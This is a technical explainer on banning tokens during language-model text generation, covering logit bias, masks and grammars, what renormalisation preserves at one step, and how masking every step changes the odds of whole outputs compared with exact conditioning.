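# Banning tokens during text generation: what renormalising preserves and what it changes

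## What is a token ban, and what could it mean to preserve a model's behaviour?

A token ban prevents a language model from producing chosen units of text, called tokens, while it writes. At every step, the software sets the probability of each banned token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again sum to one. This requires no retraining and leaves the model's weights unchanged. People use bans to keep out offensive words and overused phrases, and a more elaborate version forces the output into a format that another program can read. Whether a ban preserves the rest of the model's behaviour depends on what "the rest" means, and on some arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

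### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes the tokens of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Latitude used for its text game AI Dungeon. GPT-3 had about 50,000 tokens. A common word usually has its own token, and often several. For example, "Paris" is one token and " Paris", with a space in front, is another. The lowercase " paris" is too rare to have its own token, so GPT-3 built it from " par" and "is".

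To continue a text, the network takes in everything so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already produced, and computes one number for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a probability above zero, so any of these tokens can in principle come next.

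The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, because each output becomes part of the next input.

When Latitude asked GPT-3 what the capital of France is, the model assigned a probability of 41% to " Paris" as the next token, 13% to "par", and between 1% and 2% each to " France", " The" and " fr". The remaining probability was spread over thousands of other tokens.

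A whole output has a probability too, and it is the product of the step probabilities. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives " Paris" a probability of 0.41 and then gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after it, the output begins with " Paris." with a probability of 0.41 × 0.5, or about 0.2. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so choosing a different token at one step changes the network's input at every later step, even though the network itself stays the same.

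Two common settings reshape these probabilities before the draw. Temperature makes the distribution flatter or more peaked, and at a temperature of zero the software takes the most likely token each time. Top_p truncates the distribution, keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability. Below, p stands for the distribution at a temperature of 1, with no truncation and no ban.

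### Where the ban enters

A ban acts on the logits, before the softmax. OpenAI's developer reference, *Create chat completion*, documents a parameter named logit_bias, which takes a list of tokens, each with a number from -100 to 100 that the software adds to the token's logit before sampling. OpenAI says that values between -1 and 1 make a token somewhat less or more likely, while -100 should amount to a ban and 100 to forcing the token. A finite bias can't reduce a probability to zero, but the difference is negligible at -100, which divides the token's odds against every other token by about 10⁴³.

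Smaller values behave like penalties, and finding a good one takes some trial and error. Latitude first gave " Paris" a bias of -1 in the question about France. The answer was still " Paris", now only just ahead of " par". With a bias of -10, the model produced " par" instead and spelled out the lowercase " paris". The name disappeared only when Latitude also put -10 on " par", and the output became "France is a country".

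An OpenAI help article gives some examples. Asked to finish "Once upon a", a model will almost certainly start with " time". When OpenAI banned both "time" and " time", gpt-3.5-turbo continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the opening of Poe's *The Raven*. In a recipe generator for a cook without a pot, banning "pot" may lead the model to write "saucepan" instead. The article also describes making the word "microwave" more likely for a site with microwave recipes. A bias of 1 often failed to produce the word and 10 produced it too often, so OpenAI settled on 5.

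Open-source software for running models has the same feature, often called a bad-word list. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the parameter is bad_words_ids. A forum thread, *Exclude words from GPT-2 generate( )*, quotes the documentation, which describes it as a list of token ids that the model may not generate. The server software vLLM accepts plain words under bad_words and also has a logit_bias parameter. With a third parameter, allowed_token_ids, the operator instead lists the tokens that may appear, and the software removes all others.

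### Fixed lists and grammars

The simplest ban is a fixed list of tokens that are banned at every step. In AI Dungeon, players could ban words from their own stories, and some banned "suddenly" because it tended to come just before their character's death. Latitude, the game's developer, found three single-token forms of the word and set all of them to -100. It also kept its own lists of inappropriate words for the game's safe modes. Overused phrases are a newer target, now that so many readers recognise the words that language models overuse.

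A word that spans several tokens is harder to ban with a fixed list of tokens. Latitude lowered the chance of the word's first token, and acknowledged that this could block innocent words that begin the same way. vLLM blocks only the word's last token, and only when the most recent tokens match all the earlier ones. It does this by adding a constant named "smallest logit" to the last token's score. So even a list of banned words can block different tokens at different points in the text.

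Grammars take that idea much further. A developer may want the output to be valid JSON (a common text format for passing data between programs) or a correct database query. Suppose a schema (a description of the fields a JSON object must contain) requires a numeric field called "age". Right after the colon, the next character can only be a digit, a minus sign or a space, so the software removes nearly the whole vocabulary. A few tokens later, the output may be inside a free-text field, where almost any token is allowed.

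*Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engine uses a grammar to decide which tokens to ban. The engine tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar, works out which symbols could legally come next, and matches those against the model's vocabulary. This produces a mask that marks every token as allowed or banned. In one of the paper's examples, a small model called Qwen3-0.6B is writing code in TileLang, a specialised programming language, and must next write the name of a data buffer. A grammar that accepts any well-formed name allows 32,451 tokens at that position. A stricter grammar, built while the model writes, allows only tokens that begin the name of a buffer the program has already declared.

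A list of three banned spellings of "suddenly" and a grammar for TileLang change the probabilities in the same way. At each step, the software sets the logits of all tokens outside an allowed set to minus infinity (or near enough), which in effect divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, and then samples. This procedure is called masked sampling, and q denotes the distribution of outputs it produces. The allowed set is constant for a fixed list, while for a grammar it depends on the text so far. Anything true of masked sampling in general applies to both, but a grammar usually removes far more of the vocabulary, so the consequences may be far larger.

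Unlike an instruction in the prompt, the ban is not part of the network's input. Someone who writes "do not use the word *pot*" changes the text that the network conditions on, which shifts all the logits, perhaps in favour of recipes that don't need a pot. With a mask, the network computes the same logits for a given text as it would without the ban, and the software removes "pot" when it would have come up. According to Zhang and colleagues, the advantage of a mask is that it makes an output impossible, while prompting and retraining only make it unlikely. They add that this guarantee covers only what the procedure can emit, so a program that obeys the grammar can still be wrong.

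### Which current models still accept a ban

OpenAI's documentation leaves it unclear whether logit_bias works with the company's newest models. The reference still describes the parameter, and its sample request from November 2026 uses GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. But OpenAI warns on the same page that support for parameters can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write a stretch of hidden working before they answer. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and the parameters that return token probabilities whenever reasoning is switched on. The guide does not mention logit_bias, so it doesn't confirm that the setting works.

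Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Its documentation for reasoning models, whose feature tables go up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), explicitly lists logit_bias as unsupported. Yet the same tables show that nearly every model supports structured outputs, which make a model's output follow a JSON schema. Microsoft also describes a tool that lets developers supply their own grammar to the GPT-5 series.

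Older models that do not reason first are still available. In October 2026, OpenAI listed gpt-4.1 and gpt-4o for the same interface without a shutdown date. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the "Once upon a" example.

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights doesn't have these problems, because they control the sampling software. vLLM's current version supports word bans, biases, allow-lists and grammars. SGLang, another open-source server, documents logit_bias in *OpenAI APIs*, with the same range from -100 to 100.

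For the leading closed models, format constraints remain better supported than word bans. OpenAI's advice on stock phrases is consistent with this. The company suggests a paragraph of instructions in the prompt to keep GPT-6 from writing "delve", "foster" or "leverage", although logit_bias was once advertised for banning single words.

### Three meanings of "preserved"

A ban necessarily changes the model's output distribution, since the forbidden tokens had some probability before and have none after. A claim that the model "otherwise behaves as before" can only be about the rest of the distribution, and people who make that claim may mean quite different things.

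1. One-step odds. Suppose that after "Once upon a" the unmodified model gives " midnight" a probability of 3% and " hill" 1%. With " time" banned, both will probably go up. The one-step odds are preserved if " midnight" is still three times as likely as " hill", and likewise for every other pair of allowed tokens.

2. Whole-output odds. Now take complete texts. Suppose the unmodified model writes one particular ghost story three times as often as one particular fairy tale, and neither contains a forbidden token. The whole-output odds are preserved if the ratio is still three to one under the ban, and likewise for every other pair of permitted texts. One could get this result by brute force: run the unmodified model many times, throw away every text that breaks the rule, and keep the rest untouched. The distribution of the texts that remain is the exact conditional distribution, which the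 symbol p* denotes.

3. Observed behaviour. Here someone runs the model with and without the ban on the same tasks and compares the results. Are the answers as often correct? Is the style the same, and the length? Does the model refuse the same requests?

A proof from the definition of masked sampling can settle whether it preserves each of the two kinds of odds, for any model and without an experiment. Observed behaviour has to be measured, and a result for recipes may not hold for algebra.

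Preserving the relative odds of permitted outputs also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In Latitude's example, a procedure could preserve those odds exactly and still fail the question about France, because the ban targets the correct answer. Conversely, a ban on "pot" might change the probabilities of thousands of possible recipes, but the cook with the saucepan wouldn't notice.

Which meaning matters depends on the user. The owner of a recipe site needs good recipes and can ignore the distribution behind them. A researcher might instead sample from a model under a ban to estimate how often the unmodified model would write one permitted output rather than another. Even good outputs can have the wrong odds, so the researcher needs the ban to preserve the relative odds of whole outputs.

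## What does renormalising preserve at a single step, and how else could the removed probability be shared out?

At a single step, a token ban exactly preserves the odds between allowed tokens, for any model and any list of banned tokens. The following example shows why, and how other sampling settings affect the result. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to a banned token, 0.30 to token A, 0.08 to token B and 0.02 to token C. For now, the example leaves out the tens of thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary.

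### Dividing by the allowed mass

The ban sets the unwanted token's logit to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Softmax therefore divides each remaining exponential by a smaller sum than before. For an allowed token i:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ) = pᵢ / α

The sum is over the allowed tokens only, and α, the allowed mass, is their total probability under the unmodified model. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the middle expression by the old softmax sum gives the right-hand one. In the example, α is 0.40, so the probability of A becomes 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, that of B becomes 0.20 and that of C becomes 0.05.

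Every allowed probability has grown by the same factor, 1/α, which cancels in any ratio:

qᵢ / qⱼ = (pᵢ / α) / (pⱼ / α) = pᵢ / pⱼ

A is still 15 times as likely as C after the ban, but the differences in probability change. A's lead over B grows from 0.22 to 0.55.

Setting banned tokens' logits to minus infinity gives the same result as dividing the allowed probabilities by their sum, so replacing the first method with the second does not avoid this growth. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, proposes that replacement, calling the first method naive because scaling by 1/α exaggerates small differences between allowed tokens. The paper writes out the same formula for both methods.

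Lee compared the replacement with the ordinary mask on 90 open-ended questions in Korean, using four Qwen2.5 models with Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters banned, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. With the largest model, the replacement averaged 4.97 and the mask 4.93, a difference of three points over all 90 answers. The 7B model averaged 4.90 with both methods. The replacement reduced the variance of the scores from 0.085 to 0.055 with the largest model but raised it from 1.86 to 1.98 with the smallest. None of the four differences in average score exceeds one standard error, so they are about as large as one would expect from running the same sampler twice.

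### Redrawing gives the same result

Another way to sample from q is to draw repeatedly from the unchanged p, discarding banned tokens, until an allowed one comes up.

Token A can come up on the first draw, with a probability of 0.30. It can come up on the second draw after one banned token, with a probability of 0.60 × 0.30, or on the third after two, and so on:

0.30 × (1 + 0.60 + 0.60² + …) = 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

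In general the series adds up to pᵢ / α. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to save time. Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and checking every token against a complicated rule can be very slow. Redrawing only requires checking the tokens drawn, and it takes 1/α draws on average, or 2.5 in the example.

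When α is tiny, redrawing can take longer than checking the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues therefore also describe a version that removes each rejected token so it can't be drawn again. Removing a token doesn't change the relative odds of the others, so this version also samples from q. In the example, it needs at most two draws, and 1.6 on average.

At a single step, banning tokens and renormalising gives the same distribution as redrawing the next token until it is allowed. Redrawing a whole text until it contains no banned tokens gives a different distribution, and explaining why requires looking at more than one step.

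### How far the new distribution is from the old one

The usual measure of distance here is the KL divergence. For a distribution r that replaces p, it is:

KL(r‖p) = Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ / pᵢ)

This is the average, over tokens drawn from r, of the logarithm of how much more likely r makes them than p did. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For q the calculation is short, because every token that can still come up has become more likely by the same factor 1/α:

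KL(q‖p) = log(1/α)

In the example this is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats. It is only 0.01 nats when the banned token had a probability of 0.01, but 6.9 nats when the mask leaves a thousandth of the probability.

No other distribution over the allowed tokens has a smaller KL divergence from p. To see this, let r be any such distribution. Since pᵢ = α qᵢ for every allowed token, substituting into the definition gives:

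KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/α)

The second term does not depend on r. The first is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals q. For this reason, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, describe masking as a projection, in which the sampler moves at each step to the nearest distribution, in KL divergence, that obeys the constraint.

The nearest allowed distribution can still be far from the model's original one. Reddy and colleagues give a toy example in which a model must answer an algebra question inside a JSON object. The model favours tokens that start an ordinary sentence, such as "Ok" or "Th", but the format allows only about 1% of the vocabulary. The total probability of the allowed tokens stays below 0.53 throughout and is close to zero for the first few tokens. At some positions a format allows only one token, which then gets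 a probability of 1 however low its original probability was. Renormalising still preserves the one-step odds there, but only because there is no second allowed token to compare with.

Which distribution is "nearest" to the original also depends on how distance is measured. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and equals the largest change in the probability of any event. In the example it is (0.60 + 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.60, and in general it is 1 − α. No rule can achieve a smaller distance, because all the banned probability must move to allowed tokens. Any rule that moves it without lowering the probability of an allowed token gives the same distance. Even giving the whole 0.60 to C, the least likely of the three allowed tokens, would give 0.60, so total variation distance provides no reason to prefer dividing by α to that rule.

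A language model estimates how text continues, so one might want to stay close to the true distribution rather than to the model. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) proves that when the banned tokens can't come next, zeroing them and renormalising never takes the model further from the true distribution. The model's KL divergence from that distribution falls by log(1/α), the same amount by which q diverges from p. If the banned token in the example were impossible, banning it would reduce the divergence by 0.92 nats. In practice, the paper found that the model already gave impossible tokens much lower probabilities than possible ones, so there was less to gain. The proof doesn't apply to a ban on "suddenly", since people do write that word.

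### The order of the ban and the other settings

Most samplers also truncate the distribution, and the result can depend on whether they do so before or after the ban. With top_p at 0.9, for example, a sampler keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least 0.9.

If truncation comes first, the sampler keeps the banned token and A, whose probabilities sum to exactly 0.90, and discards B and C. The ban then removes the more likely of the two kept tokens, which leaves A with a probability of 1.

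If the ban comes first, the sampler works with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. A and B add up to 0.95, so the sampler keeps both, and rescaling gives them about 0.79 and 0.21.

In the first case, the banned token uses up two thirds of the top_p allowance and contributes nothing to the output. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, has the same problem, because truncating first with k = 2 again leaves only A.

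Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is 0.2, B is dropped when min-p runs before the ban (0.08 / 0.60 is 0.13) and kept when it runs after (0.08 / 0.30 is 0.27). The order matters only if the ban removes the most likely token, because min-p uses only each token's ratio to the most likely one.

Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, which raises each probability to a power before rescaling. A true ban gives the same final distribution whether it is applied before or after temperature, but temperature changes how much probability the ban removes. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution, so the banned token's share before the ban rises from 0.60 to 0.79 and α falls to 0.21. At a temperature of 2, α is 0.56.

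At a temperature of zero, a ban has no effect unless it removes the most likely token, in which case the next most likely token replaces it. vLLM's *Logits Processors* classifies settings by whether they can change which token is most likely. Min-p never does, so vLLM can skip it when every request is set to pick the most likely token, but it always has to apply a mask because a mask may change which token that is.

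According to its documentation, vLLM applies the allow-list first, then banned words, logit biases and repetition penalties, then temperature, then min-p, and finally top-k and top-p. Someone who bans a token in vLLM therefore gets the second of the two results above, with both A and B still available. If the user asks for token probabilities, vLLM by default reports their values from before all these steps, so the banned token appears with its original probability of 0.60.

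Another open-source program, llama.cpp, mixes the two orders when it enforces a grammar. It runs its chain of samplers without the grammar, draws a token and checks whether the token fits. If it doesn't, the program applies the grammar, then runs the chain again and draws a second time. Checking one token is faster than checking all of them. *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling* (ggerganov, 2025) restored this shortcut in December 2025.

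With no truncation, the shortcut samples exactly from q. A's chance, for example, is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.75. Adding top_p at 0.9 to the chain limits the first draw to the banned token and A, and the second to A and B. A then has a probability of 0.86 and B has 0.14, which is between the results of the two pure orders. The same model, ban and top_p value can therefore give B a probability of 0, 0.14 or 0.21, depending on the software.

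### Penalties

A finite logit bias b multiplies the token's weight by eᵇ and then rescales everything. If the token had probability u, it ends up with:

u eᵇ / (u eᵇ + 1 − u)

Penalties multiply the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor, so they preserve the odds among those tokens, as a ban does. The table gives the result for the example, with the KL divergence from p in the last column.

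| Bias | Unwanted token | A | B | C | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| ban | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

A bias of −5 has nearly the same effect as a ban unless the token was very likely to begin with. Even so, a token left with a 1% chance will probably appear at least once if the same situation arises a hundred times in a long text. If the unwanted token had a 99% chance before the penalty, a bias of −5 would still leave it at about 40%. A penalty is therefore least effective where the token is most probable, which may be just where the user most wants to avoid it.

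This also explains why a bias of −1 didn't displace " Paris" in Latitude's test. The bias cut the token's weight to 0.15, still above the runner-up's 0.13. When the sampler always takes the top token, a penalty has no effect until it pushes that token's weight below the runner-up's, and then the sampler always picks the runner-up. In the running example, the sampler switches to A at a bias of about −0.7.

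The strength of a penalty, unlike that of a ban, depends on the temperature. vLLM adds the bias before it divides by the temperature, so a bias of −2 acts like −4 at a temperature of 0.5 and like −1 at a temperature of 2. The unwanted token has a probability of 0.06 at the lower temperature and 0.23 at the higher one. Users therefore have to retune the bias when they change the temperature.

A penalty has the advantage that the model can still use the unwanted token when every alternative is very poor. Some methods for banning phrases build on this.

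### Other ways to share out the probability

Dividing by α scales the probability of every allowed token by the same factor. Is there a reason to do this, other than that softmax does it automatically?

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, put the question in a general form. They describe a sampler as choosing a whole distribution r over tokens, and only then drawing from it. The sampler picks the r that maximises

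Σ rᵢ zᵢ − λ Ω(r)

where the first term is the average logit, Ω penalises some property of the distribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A separate constraint can limit which tokens r may use.

When λ is zero, the best choice is to put all the probability on the top token. If Ω is negative entropy, which penalises concentrated distributions, the solution is softmax at temperature λ. Adding a constraint on the tokens gives top-k or top-p. The framework also allows constraints that exclude invalid continuations, and a ban is such a constraint. With the entropy penalty and λ = 1, the solution under a ban is q.

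Replacing the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities gives sparsemax, which can assign unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero. For three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 2, softmax gives 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Proportional sharing therefore follows from the choice of entropy, and someone who wants to treat unlikely tokens differently can choose another penalty.

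Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, work out what else there is. They start from probabilities that have survived truncation and so add up to less than one, and look for the nearest proper distribution. For distance they use Bregman divergences, a large class that includes both KL divergence and squared error. Each one comes from a convex function φ:

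D(r, p) = Σ [φ(rᵢ) − φ(pᵢ) − φ′(pᵢ)(rᵢ − pᵢ)]

Each term is the gap at rᵢ between the curve φ and its tangent at pᵢ. Minimising the total, subject to the new probabilities adding up to one, gives φ′(rᵢ) = φ′(pᵢ) + ν for every token that ends up with a positive probability, where ν is the same for all of them. The rule therefore moves these tokens by an equal amount on the scale set by φ′.

For KL divergence, φ(x) is x log x and the scale is logarithmic. Adding the same amount to every logarithm multiplies every probability by the same factor, which must be 1/α for the probabilities to sum to 1. For squared error, φ(x) is x²/2 and the scale is the probability itself, so each remaining token gets an equal share of the removed probability. In the example, each gets 0.60 / 3 = 0.20, giving 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22.

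A single parameter connects these cases. Noarov and colleagues call it α, but here it will be *a*, to keep it apart from the allowed mass:

rᵢ = (pᵢᵃ⁻¹ + ν)^(1/(a−1))

As *a* approaches 1 this becomes ordinary division, and *a* = 2 is the equal share. At one extreme the whole missing amount goes to the most likely token. At the other, the rule raises the lowest probabilities to a common level, as water fills the low parts of a basin. These are the results for the example:

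| Rule | A | B | C | A relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all to the top token (*a* → −∞) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 45 |
| division by the sum (*a* = 1) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 15 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| equal share (*a* = 2) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| filling up (*a* → ∞) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

Only division keeps A 15 times as likely as C. Sharing the removed probability equally makes C eleven times as likely as it was and A less than twice as likely. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from p of 1.13 nats, compared with 0.92 for division. Equal sharing does minimise squared error, by construction.

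### Do the other rules work better?

Noarov and colleagues tested *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 2 against ordinary top-k, using the same values of k, from 5 to 50, for each rule. For open-ended text, they gave GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.1 8B the first 35 tokens of web pages and generated up to 256 more at a temperature of 1. They compared the results with human continuations on perplexity (roughly, how poorly the model predicts a text) and on how often a text immediately repeats a run of two or more tokens. The equal share came closest to human text on both measures. That makes sense, because ordinary top-k gives part of the removed probability to tokens that were already very likely, which makes the text more predictable and repetitive. On MAUVE, a broader measure of similarity to human text, the advantage was slight and not statistically significant.

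The mathematics test used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Here k was also set afresh at every step under the new rules, using a penalty for each token kept, while ordinary top-k used a fixed k equal to the average of those values. The choice of rule made little difference at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama got about 84% or 85% of the problems right under every rule. At a temperature of 1, with the smallest penalty per token, it did slightly worse under the new rules, at about 77% compared with 79%.

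The large differences appeared at a temperature of 1.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the lowest price per token, including on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The standard errors are between 1 and 1.5 points.

| Model and test | *a* = 1.5 | matched top-k | *a* = 2 | matched top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 57.2 | 43.2 | 65.0 | 58.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, GSM8K | 72.3 | 62.6 | 76.0 | 65.8 |
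| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 49.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.3 |

The sharing rule may not be the main reason for Llama's 14-point gain. A fixed k keeps the same number of tokens even when the next token is nearly certain, and at a high temperature the extra ones can cause mistakes in a calculation. The new rules adapted k to the situation as well as sharing the removed probability differently, and the mathematics test doesn't separate the two effects. The text experiment isolated the effect of sharing by holding k fixed, and the benefits there were modest. Anyone who wants correct answers would set the temperature to 0.3, which gives far better results than any in the table.

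### What carries over to bans

All of these experiments concern top-k. The formulas work for any set of surviving tokens, so one could also apply them after a ban, but bans differ from truncation in two ways.

Top-k removes the least likely tokens and always keeps the most likely one. Noarov and colleagues prove that keeping the most likely tokens is optimal for their objectives, which justifies top-k but not a ban that removes the most likely token. The evidence about how best to redistribute probability from a long tail of unlikely tokens may also not apply when a single token with probability 0.60 is removed.

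The other difference is the number of survivors. With k at 50 or less, an equal share goes to tokens that are at least somewhat plausible under the model. Banning one token leaves the rest of the vocabulary in place, so in a vocabulary of 50,000, sharing 0.60 equally adds about 0.000012 to each survivor. A's probability stays near 0.30, and almost all of the 0.60 goes to tokens that make no sense in the sentence. The model would then pick a nearly random token more than half the time. Division by α avoids this because a token with almost no probability gets almost none of the share.

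Anyone who wants a flatter rule should therefore ban first, divide by α, truncate, and apply the flatter rule only to what the truncation removed. For the ban itself, ordinary division looks like the sensible default because it preserves the odds, needs no extra setting, and doesn't depend on how many useless tokens the vocabulary contains.

### What no one-step rule can take into account

Every map that Noarov and colleagues consider depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings, so if two tokens swap probabilities, they swap shares too. If "pot" is banned from a recipe, its probability would ideally go to "saucepan". But if "saucepan" and "salad" are equally likely at that point, each of these maps gives them the same share. Division by α gives "saucepan" a larger share than "salad" only in proportion to how much more likely it already was.

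A one-step rule might group tokens by meaning, but it still couldn't account for what is likely to follow each token. For example, when " Paris" was penalised, Latitude's model began the lowercase name with " par". That token was allowed and had the highest remaining probability, and any of the rules in the table would have kept it on top. It was a bad choice because most of its likely continuations spelled out the name that the ban was meant to prevent. The current step's probabilities don't include that information. To use it, a sampler would need the probability that each allowed token leads to a permitted ending.

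## Why does masking every step change the distribution over whole outputs?

Masked sampling picks each token without considering how likely it is to lead to a banned token later. By the time the mask removes a token, the sampler has already written the words that made that token likely. This changes the odds between whole outputs, even though each step preserves the odds between allowed tokens.

### An example with two openings

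Suppose a model begins a story with either "Once upon a" (A) or "It was a" (B), each with probability 0.5, and treat each opening as a single step. The user has banned "time", which the model would otherwise write next with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. For simplicity, assume the word can't appear anywhere else.

Of 1,000 stories from the unmodified model, on average 500 begin with A, and 450 of these continue with "time". The other 500 begin with B, and 50 of these continue with "time". If we discard every story that contains the banned word, 50 with A and 450 with B remain, a split of 10/90. This is the exact conditional distribution, p*.

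Masked sampling also begins 500 stories with A and 500 with B, because neither opening contains the banned word. But when "time" would have come next, the sampler picks another word and keeps the story. Half of the masked outputs still begin with the opening after which the model gave "time" a 90% chance, whereas only a tenth of outputs do under p*.

The error happens at the first step, where the mask removes nothing. At the second step the mask removes "time", and renormalising gives exactly the right odds among the remaining words.

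### The probability of a whole output

Masked sampling divides the probability of each token by the allowed mass at that step. The allowed mass depends on the text so far, so let αₜ be its value just before token t. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a permitted output y:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The exact conditional distribution divides by something else:

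p*(y | x) = p(y | x) / P(permitted)

Here P(permitted) is the total probability that the unmodified model gives to all permitted outputs. It is the same for every permitted output, whereas the product of allowed masses can differ between outputs.

In the example, the permitted stories that begin with A have a total probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 under the unmodified model. Their allowed masses are 1 and 0.1, so masking raises the total to 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. For the permitted stories that begin with B, masking raises the total from 0.45 to 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. P(permitted) is 0.5, so p* gives the A stories a total of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and the B stories a total of 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

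Masking every step divides each remaining output's probability by the product of its allowed masses. This product varies between outputs, so the division changes their relative odds, whereas dividing by one constant would preserve them. Suppose again that the unmodified model writes a certain ghost story three times as often as a certain fairy tale. Suppose also that "suddenly" is banned, and that the model gave it a probability of 0.5 at two points in the ghost story and almost zero everywhere else in both stories. The product of allowed masses is then 0.25 for the ghost story and about 1 for the fairy tale, so masked sampling makes the ghost story about twelve times as likely as the fairy tale. The outputs that gain most from a ban are those in which the model was most likely to use the banned word.

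Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, use the same allowed masses to undo the distortion. If each masked text is weighted by the product of its allowed masses, a large collection of masked texts approximates p*. The ghost story would then get a quarter of the fairy tale's weight, which restores the ratio of three to one.

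### The correct rule for each step

A sampler can also draw from p* directly, one token at a time, given the survival probability of each prefix. This is the chance that the unmodified model would finish from that prefix without breaking the constraint. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write it as h. In the example, h is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Before the first step, h is their average, 0.5, which is P(permitted).

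The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Among the texts that turn out to be permitted, the share that continue with token v is the model's probability for v, times the chance of a permitted ending after v, divided by the chance of a permitted ending before the model chose v:

p*(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

For opening A this gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1, as it should. A token becomes more likely if it raises the chance of finishing without breaking the constraint, and less likely if it lowers that chance. A token that breaks the constraint has h = 0, so the rule excludes it without a separate mask.

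Multiplying these steps together gives the formula for whole outputs. The h in each denominator is the same as the h in the previous step's numerator, so nearly all the h values cancel. The only h values left are that of the finished text in the numerator, which is 1 if the text is permitted, and that of the empty text in the denominator, which is P(permitted).

Probability theorists call this Doob's h-transform, a general way to condition a random process on something that happens at the end. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) credits it to work by Doob in 1957 and applies it to diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds.

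Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that this rule reduces to masking if h is 1 for every allowed token. The numerator is then p(v | prefix), and the denominator, which averages h over the next tokens, becomes the allowed mass. In effect, masking treats every allowed token as certain to lead to a permitted ending.

Samplers use the mask anyway because h is hard to compute. It is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, note that the exact calculation is often intractable even for a rule as simple as requiring a given keyword at the end of a sentence. Nie and colleagues prove that the calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which puts it among the hardest counting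 problems. This is true even for a language model that draws each token independently. Practical corrections therefore estimate h or avoid computing it.

### When masking gets a step right

At a given step, masked sampling agrees with p* if and only if h is the same for every allowed token. This is because both rules start from the same probabilities, but masking multiplies all the allowed ones by a common factor, while the correct rule multiplies each by a factor proportional to its h. If the condition holds at every step the sampler can reach, the two distributions over whole outputs are identical.

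It holds at the second step of the example, where every word except "time" has an h of 1. It would also hold at the first step if "time" were equally likely after both openings. Masking therefore distorts the odds when some allowed tokens make the banned word more likely than others do, not merely because the word is common.

Alpay and Senturk also bound the error when the values of h are unequal. The KL divergence of the masked step from the correct one works out as

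log(average of h) − average of log h

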